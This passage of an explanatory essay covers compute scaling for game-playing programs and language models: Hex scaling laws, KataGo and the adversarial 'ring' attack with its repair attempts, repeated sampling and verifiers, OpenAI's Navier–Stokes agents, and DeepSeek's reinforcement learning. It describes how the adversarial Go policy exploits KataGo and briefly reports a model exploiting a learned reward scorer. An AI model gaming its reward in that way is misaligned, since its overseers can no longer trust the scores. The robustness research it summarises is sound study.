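| One network for both moves and results, instead of two | About 600 |

If a tenfold increase in search adds 500 points, the two design changes together added about as much as a 250-fold increase would. If the returns to search had already begun to shrink, it would take an even larger increase to match them. However, part of the gain from combining the two networks came from efficiency, since a single network takes less computing and leaves time for more simulations.

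### Predicting large Hex boards from small ones

DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero's training runs were far too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so Jones (2021) used Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same at every board size, so an experimenter can make the problem harder by enlarging the board and changing nothing else.

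Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and rated them by having them play about 700 million games. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far each network fell short. The training took only about 500 hours of GPU time.

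On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed an S-shaped curve. With little compute, the networks played no better than chance. With more, their ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then levelled off at perfect play. On the straight part, ten times the compute added about 500 points. Jones found no sudden jumps that would suggest a network had discovered a key insight, though Hex has very simple rules and other games may differ.

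The curves for different boards had nearly the same shape. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Perfect play on 9×9 therefore takes about 7³, or roughly 340, times as much compute as on 6×6. Training once to perfect play on every board from 3×3 to 6×6 would take about 0.3 percent of the compute needed for 9×9.

Jones fitted the formula to small boards only and compared its predictions with the results on larger ones. The errors were small and shrank exponentially as the fit included more board sizes. This goes further than most scaling laws, which predict how a larger model will do at the same task. But the formula relied on knowing how strong perfect play is, which nobody knows for full-sized Go.

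### Exchanging training for search

Jones also varied the search during play, from a single position to 512 positions per move. A network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. For a fixed level of play, the search S therefore falls with training compute C roughly as

S ∝ C^(−1.18)

The exponent, about 1.18, is the base-10 logarithm of 15. Ten times the training added about 500 points, so ten times the search added about 500/1.18, or 425 points.

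The table applies this exchange rate to a made-up program that starts out searching 450 positions per move. It assumes the network stays the same size and uses 500,000 FLOP per position, Jones's figure for a network that can learn to play perfectly on a 9×9 board.

| Training compute | Positions searched per move | Compute per move |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP | 450 | 225 million FLOP |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 30 | 15 million FLOP |
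| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2 | 1 million FLOP |

All three versions play equally well. The second needs 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more training than the first but saves 210 million FLOP per move, so it uses less compute overall after about 4.3 million moves, or 107,000 games of 40 moves each. Going from the second to the third takes ten times as much extra training and saves only 14 million FLOP per move, so recovering that compute takes about 640 million moves. Extra training therefore makes sense for a program that many people will use, while relying on search takes less total compute for one that will play only a few games. Once the program searches only one position, more training can't reduce the search any further.

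Jones had expected search to need much less computing than training, and was surprised that the two traded off almost evenly. Jones explains that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions it might meet.

### Comparing the slopes

A simple model gives a slope similar to the one in Hex. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent draws two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. With ten times as much, its chance is 10/11, or about 91 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points.

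The random-number model describes a program that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses the model's slope of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute as a baseline for judging how efficiently other methods use compute. Jones's slope of 500 points is somewhat better, and a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute would win about 70 percent of its games. Training probably does better than independent attempts because each round builds on the one before. But Jones thought the similarity to the random-number model might be a coincidence.

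Other games gave a much lower slope. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. They measured playing strength with a number γ, defined so that player 1's expected score against player 2 is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of γ, so a straight line in Elo is a power law in γ.

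In both games, strength grew as about the 0.88 power of network size when the networks trained until more training stopped helping, and as the 0.55 power of training compute when network size was well chosen. Ten times the compute added 220 Elo points, less than half the gain in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why. They studied different games from Jones and only made their networks wider, while Jones made them both wider and deeper. They also left most training settings at their default values. The gain from compute may therefore depend on the setup as well as the game, so a forecaster could not safely apply it to a new game.

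The two exponents also determine the best network size. If strength grows as N^0.88 with size and as C^0.55 with compute, the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or C^0.625. With 100 times as much compute, the best network is therefore about 18 times as large. The programs in the experiment fitted this prediction well.

If the same law held for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network would have been up to 100 times too small for its training budget. Its rating did rise very slowly towards the end of training, as one would expect if the network was too small. However, Go is a far bigger game, and AlphaGo Zero used a different kind of network. A smaller network also allows more simulations in the same thinking time, so DeepMind's choice may have been better for play than the law suggests.

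Strength stopped rising in both games once the programs came close to perfect play, so the limit was set by the game rather than the method. Larger networks do not always help even below that limit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that some AlphaZero programs got worse as their networks grew.

### The same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

KataGo, an open-source Go program, shows that better methods can greatly reduce the computing needed for self-play training. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, needed about 74 years of processor time on one type of graphics processor. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 years on the same type of processor, a reduction by a factor of about 50. KataGo still started from random moves and used no human games.

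To see where the saving came from, Wu left out one group of improvements at a time in shorter training runs and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same rating.

| Improvement | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point of the board | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Adding Go-specific information and small shortcuts | 1.55 times |
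| Searching fully on only some of the moves | 1.37 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Trying more unlikely moves without teaching the network to copy the bad ones | 1.25 times |

Predicting who owns each point helps because a lost game by itself gives the network very little information. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction shows where the mistake was. Searching fully on only some moves lets the program finish more games with the same compute, so it has more results to learn from, along with some carefully searched moves.

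The factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several of the improvements were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. Three of them had made little difference early in training, so their benefit depended on the scale of training. Differences in hardware and programming probably explain some of the remaining gap. KataGo also began with a small network and switched to larger ones as it improved, which saved compute in the early stages.

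### A weakness that more search did not remove

KataGo's training continued, and by 2022 its strongest network had used about 30 times as much processor time as the original run. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat it almost every time. The opponent trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14 percent of the compute that KataGo had used. It could evaluate positions with KataGo's network while it searched, so it learned to look for KataGo's mistakes instead of generally good moves.

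The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often just one move before. The opponent is otherwise a very weak player and loses to human amateurs.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked most of the time.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games the attack won | Games played |
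|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's deficit, converted from win rates to Elo, fell from about 620 points to about 160 as its search grew 2,400-fold. It shrank by only about 135 points for each tenfold increase, although the last two rows are based on few games.

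Elo ratings also cannot describe all these players at once, because their results are circular. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo. Jones had worried about results like this and rated the Hex networks again using only games against one top player. The curves kept their shape, but the slope rose from about 510 to 600 points. That check would not reveal a rare weakness that none of the players exploited.

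People can learn the attack too. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacking program's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other people have used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

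### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won 47 percent of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each program. The second figure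 for the December 2023 version comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separate new attacker | 512 | 81% |
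| After nine rounds, separate new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks take more computing, and extra search stopped one of the new attackers almost completely. But every program in the table still lost to some version of the ring strategy. The differences between versions look minor to people, who can defend against all of them about equally well. The programs learned to handle the versions they had encountered without learning the general principle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations.

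The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely faces a strategy its copies would never choose. Playing ten times as many games may add very few examples of the positions it misjudges, just as more random examples add little about the rarest cases in Hutter's model. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or against a varied group of opponents. The first option would take a lot of compute, because finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

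In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that the head start was worth roughly 18 points and that KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the third by 11.5.

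Shin had studied KataGo for months, but the reports describe ordinary strong play, not the ring strategy. Some analysts had thought that a top professional might need as many as six handicap stones, so KataGo's lead over the best human seems smaller than they had assumed. However, three games are weak evidence, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo regularly even with two stones.

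## More computing per question: longer thinking and repeated attempts

Chess and Go programs play better when they search more before each move, and language models can similarly write out more working before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of working before answering. In that chain it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A model can use more computing on a question either by writing one longer chain or by attempting the question many times, with some way to pick the best answer.

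Long chains get more expensive as they grow, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the compute for one token as

2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × tokens so far) FLOP

For a model with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers of width 4,096, generating the 30,000th token takes almost twice as much compute as generating the first. One chain of 30,000 tokens therefore takes nearly one and a half times as much compute as thirty chains of 1,000 tokens. Separate attempts can also run at the same time, while the tokens within a chain must be generated one after another.

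### What o1 showed

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, brought this approach to wide attention. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a US competition for strong high-school mathematicians, against training compute in one chart and against the compute spent on thinking in another. Accuracy rises fairly steadily in both charts, but their horizontal axes are logarithmic. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, steady gains on such a chart require exponentially more compute.

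The training axis probably covers only the compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 without much of their pre-training.

OpenAI also reported what happened when each model answered every AIME question 64 times and the most common answer counted.

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 attempts |
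|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, an early version | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o gained only 4 points from 64 times the compute, while a single attempt by o1 scored 65 points higher than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of that 65-point gap probably came from o1's new training, which is a change of method. The chart for thinking compute therefore shows the returns for a model that has already learned to use a long chain of thought. An older model given the same number of tokens would have gained much less.

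The extra thinking made o1 slow. It took 70 hours on 400 abstract reasoning puzzles, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with o3 and later models. By September 2026 it was selling access to GPT-6 Astra and training a more capable model.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

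1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Practically 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

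The chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially as the model makes more attempts, much faster than error falls under the power laws for data and model size. But the average success rate over many problems can behave quite differently. If a model always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the others, its average stays at 1 percent however often it tries.

Real tests lie between these extremes. Brown and colleagues (not the Brown who led the GPT-3 paper) let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

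| Model | Task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |

Pythia-160M solved 57 percent of the MATH problems with 10,000 attempts at each. If it had had the same 0.27 percent chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved practically all of them, so its chances must have varied enormously from one problem to the next. Some of its successes may also have been lucky guesses, because MATH is graded only on the final answer. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers by hand and found it sound in over 90 percent of cases, but those answers came from a much stronger model on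 easier problems.

No Pythia model, even the one with 12 billion parameters, solved any programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if the model already has at least a slight ability to solve the problem.

### How hard problems produce a power law

For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit coverage c with

c = exp(−a · k^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants. When coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems is then close to a · k^(−b), which is a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how this can happen even though failure on each problem falls exponentially.

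The argument resembles Hutter's model of rare cases. After k attempts, the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems on which the model's chance of success per attempt is below 1/k. If the share with a chance below x is x^0.3, then 25 percent of the problems have a chance below 1 percent, 13 percent have a chance below 0.1 percent, and the average chance is 23 percent. The table compares this mixture with a set of problems that all have a 23 percent chance.

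| Attempts | Unsolved, if all problems are alike | Unsolved, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 11.3% |

Eventually, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the number of unsolved problems in the mixture. The easy problems are solved early, so those that remain are increasingly hard.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. In the example, b is 0.3. They also tested Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and found that failures fell exponentially on each problem but followed a power law on average. If even the hardest problem in a test had a 5 percent chance of being solved in each attempt, there would be no power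 law, and the failures would soon disappear.

Results from single attempts can help forecast how much many attempts would achieve. In simulated data where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the true exponent, estimating it from the spread of single-attempt chances of success gave about a tenth of the error of extending the average curve. The estimate still depends on how those chances are distributed among problems too hard for the sample to measure.

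A better model needs fewer attempts. Brown and colleagues found that coverage curves for models in the same family have similar shapes but are shifted sideways when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Switching to a larger model in the family is therefore roughly like multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, much as a compute-equivalent gain multiplies training compute.

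Whether a larger model is the better choice depends on the task. With equal compute, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model always solved more problems in at least one attempt than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH and two other mathematical tests, but the larger model was nearly always better at programming contests. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6 percent of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o fixed 24.0 percent for $39.

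### Recognising a correct answer

High coverage is of little use if you cannot tell which attempt is correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a coverage of 82.9 percent on MATH with 100 attempts and 98.4 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers by voting, by a reward model (a network trained to score answers) and by a combination of the two. With the same increase in attempts, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

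Voting levels off because more votes only make it more certain which answer is the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time. A vote among 101 attempts is then right about 98 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent if the percentages are reversed. With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common. A correct solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts adds to coverage but is never chosen by a vote.

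Choosing an answer with a learned scoring function can be more accurate than voting. When OpenAI used one to choose among 1,000 of o1's answers to each AIME question, accuracy reached 93 percent, ten percentage points higher than with voting among 64 answers. But scoring functions also make mistakes, and searching through more answers turns up more wrong ones that score highly. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* when they used a scoring function trained on another model's solutions, and they had to train a new one.

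Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are more reliable but still imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results on the same program. Of the 122 programming contest problems, 35 had solutions that were listed as correct but failed the tests.

If tests accept some wrong programs, they limit how often the chosen program is correct, and more attempts cannot raise that limit. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct and one in 100 is wrong but passes anyway. Ten wrong programs pass for every correct one, whether the model makes a thousand attempts or a million, so a program picked at random from those that pass will be correct only 9 percent of the time.

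A formal proof checker comes closest to removing this limit. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so one valid proof among millions of failures is enough. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove.

OpenAI's results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show how much a checker can improve the results of repeated attempts. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points when OpenAI's system chose which programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 with a random choice. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points without any selection, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's own grader checked the programs, but most practical work has no grader with the answers.

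### Longer thinking or a larger model

A developer can spend the compute on a larger model instead of longer answers. To compare the two, Snell and colleagues tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH. The model could revise its answer several times, or search among partial solutions using a network that scored each step. It was poor at revising and checking without special training, so the gains depended partly on a new method.

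The researchers sorted the questions into five levels according to how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Easy questions gained most from revision, since the first answer was usually on the right track. Harder ones could gain more from separate attempts or a search, which explore different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best-scored of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty.

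They then compared the model with one about 14 times as large that answered without extra thinking. How much thinking the small model can afford depends on how heavily people will use it. Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on X tokens, and would write Y tokens over its lifetime without extra thinking. Training costs 6NX FLOP and use costs 2NY. The larger model, trained on the same text, costs 14 times as much for both. If the small model writes m times as many tokens for the same total, then

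6NX + 2NmY = 14 · (6NX + 2NY)

which gives m = 14 + 39 · X/Y.

| Tokens written in use, compared with training tokens | Tokens the small model can spend for each one it would otherwise write |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 404 |
| Equally many | 53 |
| Ten times as many | 18 |

With light use, the small model often did better than the larger one on easy and medium questions, and on some hard ones. With heavy use, it kept its advantage on easy questions, but the larger model did better on harder ones. Extra thinking hardly helped on the hardest questions. This fits the arithmetic of repeated attempts, because 50 attempts that each have a near-zero chance of success still have a near-zero chance overall, while more training can raise the chance per attempt.

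The comparison probably favours longer thinking somewhat, because the larger model was trained on no more text than the smaller one. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer with that much extra training compute would do better to increase both model size and training text.

Later methods produced larger gains. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen search method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. The best method again depended on the problem's difficulty, and also on the model and the scorer. Competition mathematics suits this approach. Snell and colleagues chose MATH because they expected extra thinking to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing conclusions from it. A small model that has never learned a fact is unlikely to produce it by thinking longer.

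### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More thinking can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks where this happens. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

Models got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. When asked to reason longer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from almost 100 percent accuracy to between 85 and 90 percent. It fell to about 80 percent when the questions contained irrelevant computer code instead of the probabilities. In its written reasoning, the model kept returning to the irrelevant details and trying to use them. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it improved with more reasoning on the questions with code.

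Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to think. They sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer. With five distracting sentences, the accuracy of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. But R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the length. A model may write more because it is already confused, so longer thinking may not have caused all of the 40-point drop. On logic puzzles, most of the nine models also did worse in their longer answers, but a larger thinking budget helped several of them and had no clear effect on five.

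Claude Opus 4's decline is better evidence of harm from longer reasoning, because it appeared in both kinds of experiment. The tasks were designed to cause problems, though, and on four ordinary arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate with long reasoning. When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some to rely on misleading clues, but including a few worked examples in the prompt mostly corrected this. Longer reasoning seems risky mainly when a question is easier than it looks.

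### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 used far more compute on a single question than any of these experiments. The equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof either that the flow always stays smooth or that it can break down. A proof of breakdown may assume that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

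OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system proved that a breakdown can happen. On September 1, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. An agent here is a copy of the model that can run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with other agents in its group. The company gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that call for a proof of smoothness, and other groups the versions that call for a proof of breakdown.

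One of the easier problems on the list concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in these equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding assistant, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

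The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, a single agent working at the same speed would have needed a century to write as much. Across all the problems, the agents used about 300 billion tokens, which Willison, a software developer and blogger, priced at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck estimated the company's own costs at several million dollars.

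A team of agents that share results can do much better than the formula for independent attempts gives. Suppose a proof needs two steps, and an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding each. Independent attempts find both only once in 10,000 tries on average. If the team can recognise the first step once it is found, and all the agents then build on it, finding both takes about 200 tries on average. Checking is therefore useful during the search as well as at the end, although accepting a wrong step could mislead the whole team.

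The result doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because several other things changed too. The model was new, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the work. People chose which problem to concentrate on and directed the exchange of ideas. OpenAI has not reported running 100 agents with the same model on Navier–Stokes, or 10,000 copies of an older model, either of which would help separate the effects.

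### Where the method came from

The agents also built on a human idea. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to construct a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. According to Quanta Magazine, this differed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. By 2023, the pair had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their construction still had to be made smooth, as the prize problem requires. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's solution as closely related to a strategy suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites.

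It is disputed whether the agents also benefited from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been developing the same approach with help from several AI models. On August 15 they obtained a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI heard of their progress and that he knew of almost nobody else working on this approach. He had put drafts into Codex throughout the project. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them and got no answer. He also says that he is not accusing anyone and doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data.

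OpenAI agrees that rumours of a solution prompted its effort, and it accepts that the pair were first with a result on the Euler equations with an outside force. It denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before publication. In its announcement, it said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that even the Euler results differ, because only the pair's blowup uses an outside force.

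The mathematics gives some support to each side. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck told reporters that the agents had solved the Euler problem with a completely different method from the pair's, but that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. The similarity may have an innocent explanation, since the official problem allows a smooth force and the Madrid group's papers were already public.

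According to OpenAI, people supplied the general strategy, and the agents found the missing step and completed the proof. If the pair's drafts influenced the model, part of that step may also have come from people, and more of the agents' own contribution would be extending it from Euler to Navier–Stokes, where friction makes a blowup harder to achieve. Even a rumour can save a great deal of computing, because it suggests which of several famous problems is within reach.

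## More reinforcement learning for language models

Reasoning models learn to use a long chain of thought mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1 this way, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Learning from answers a program can check

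DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model and, without showing it how to reason, gave it questions whose answers a program could check. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one. In programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a further reward for following the required format.

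The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared every answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

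DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the AIME mathematics competition over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers. Its answers also grew much longer, so part of the gain came from longer reasoning. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

This training uses up tasks as well as compute. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers is 1.6 percent when each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being right, 81 percent when the chance is 10 percent, and 15 percent when it is 99 percent. Useful tasks are therefore neither too easy nor too hard, and they stop being useful as the model improves. A fixed list of questions doesn't get harder during training, unlike a self-play opponent, which improves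 along with the program.

DeepSeek's reasoning tasks included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions, 17,000 programming problems and 15,000 logic problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check. It also didn't use neural networks to score the answers, because a model can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes. When DeepSeek trained a model with a network that scored helpfulness, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

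### The S-shaped curve

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with this kind of training. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model was tested on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. Most of the computing went to generating answers, which occupied 64 of the 80 processors in a typical run. The other 16 updated the model.

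The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value in many of the runs, the model has made 80 percent of its gain at twice C_mid and 94 percent at four times C_mid.

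In the largest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, an S-shaped curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Its ceiling was 64.5 percent, whether or not the fit included the first 5,000 hours. A power law fitted to the same half predicted a ceiling of 100 percent with those hours and 74 percent without them.

This was a fairly easy test, however, because by the fitted values the model had made about 93 percent of its total gain after 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run added only about 5 percent more. The result supports the estimate of the ceiling, but it is weaker evidence that researchers can predict a large run from one that has barely started to improve.

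### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Some design choices raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model reach it sooner. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 points, and every change in the table was larger.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers during training | 61% | 64.5% |
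| Batches four times as large | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| A larger model | 61% | 71% |

By contrast, how the loss was averaged over answers and how the advantages were scaled mostly affected speed. Whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic added 9 points to the ceiling of an early recipe, but removing it from the final recipe, called ScaleRL, made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model.

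Short experiments can therefore favour the wrong recipe. The next table compares two versions of ScaleRL, one with answers of up to about 14,000 tokens and the other with answers of up to about 32,000. It uses Khatri and colleagues' fitted values (C_mid of 2,542 and 11,272 GPU-hours, B of 1.92 and 1.89) and assumes that both versions start at a pass rate of 30 percent.

| GPU-hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
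|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 34.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| 32,000 | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| 64,000 | 60.9% | 63.3% |

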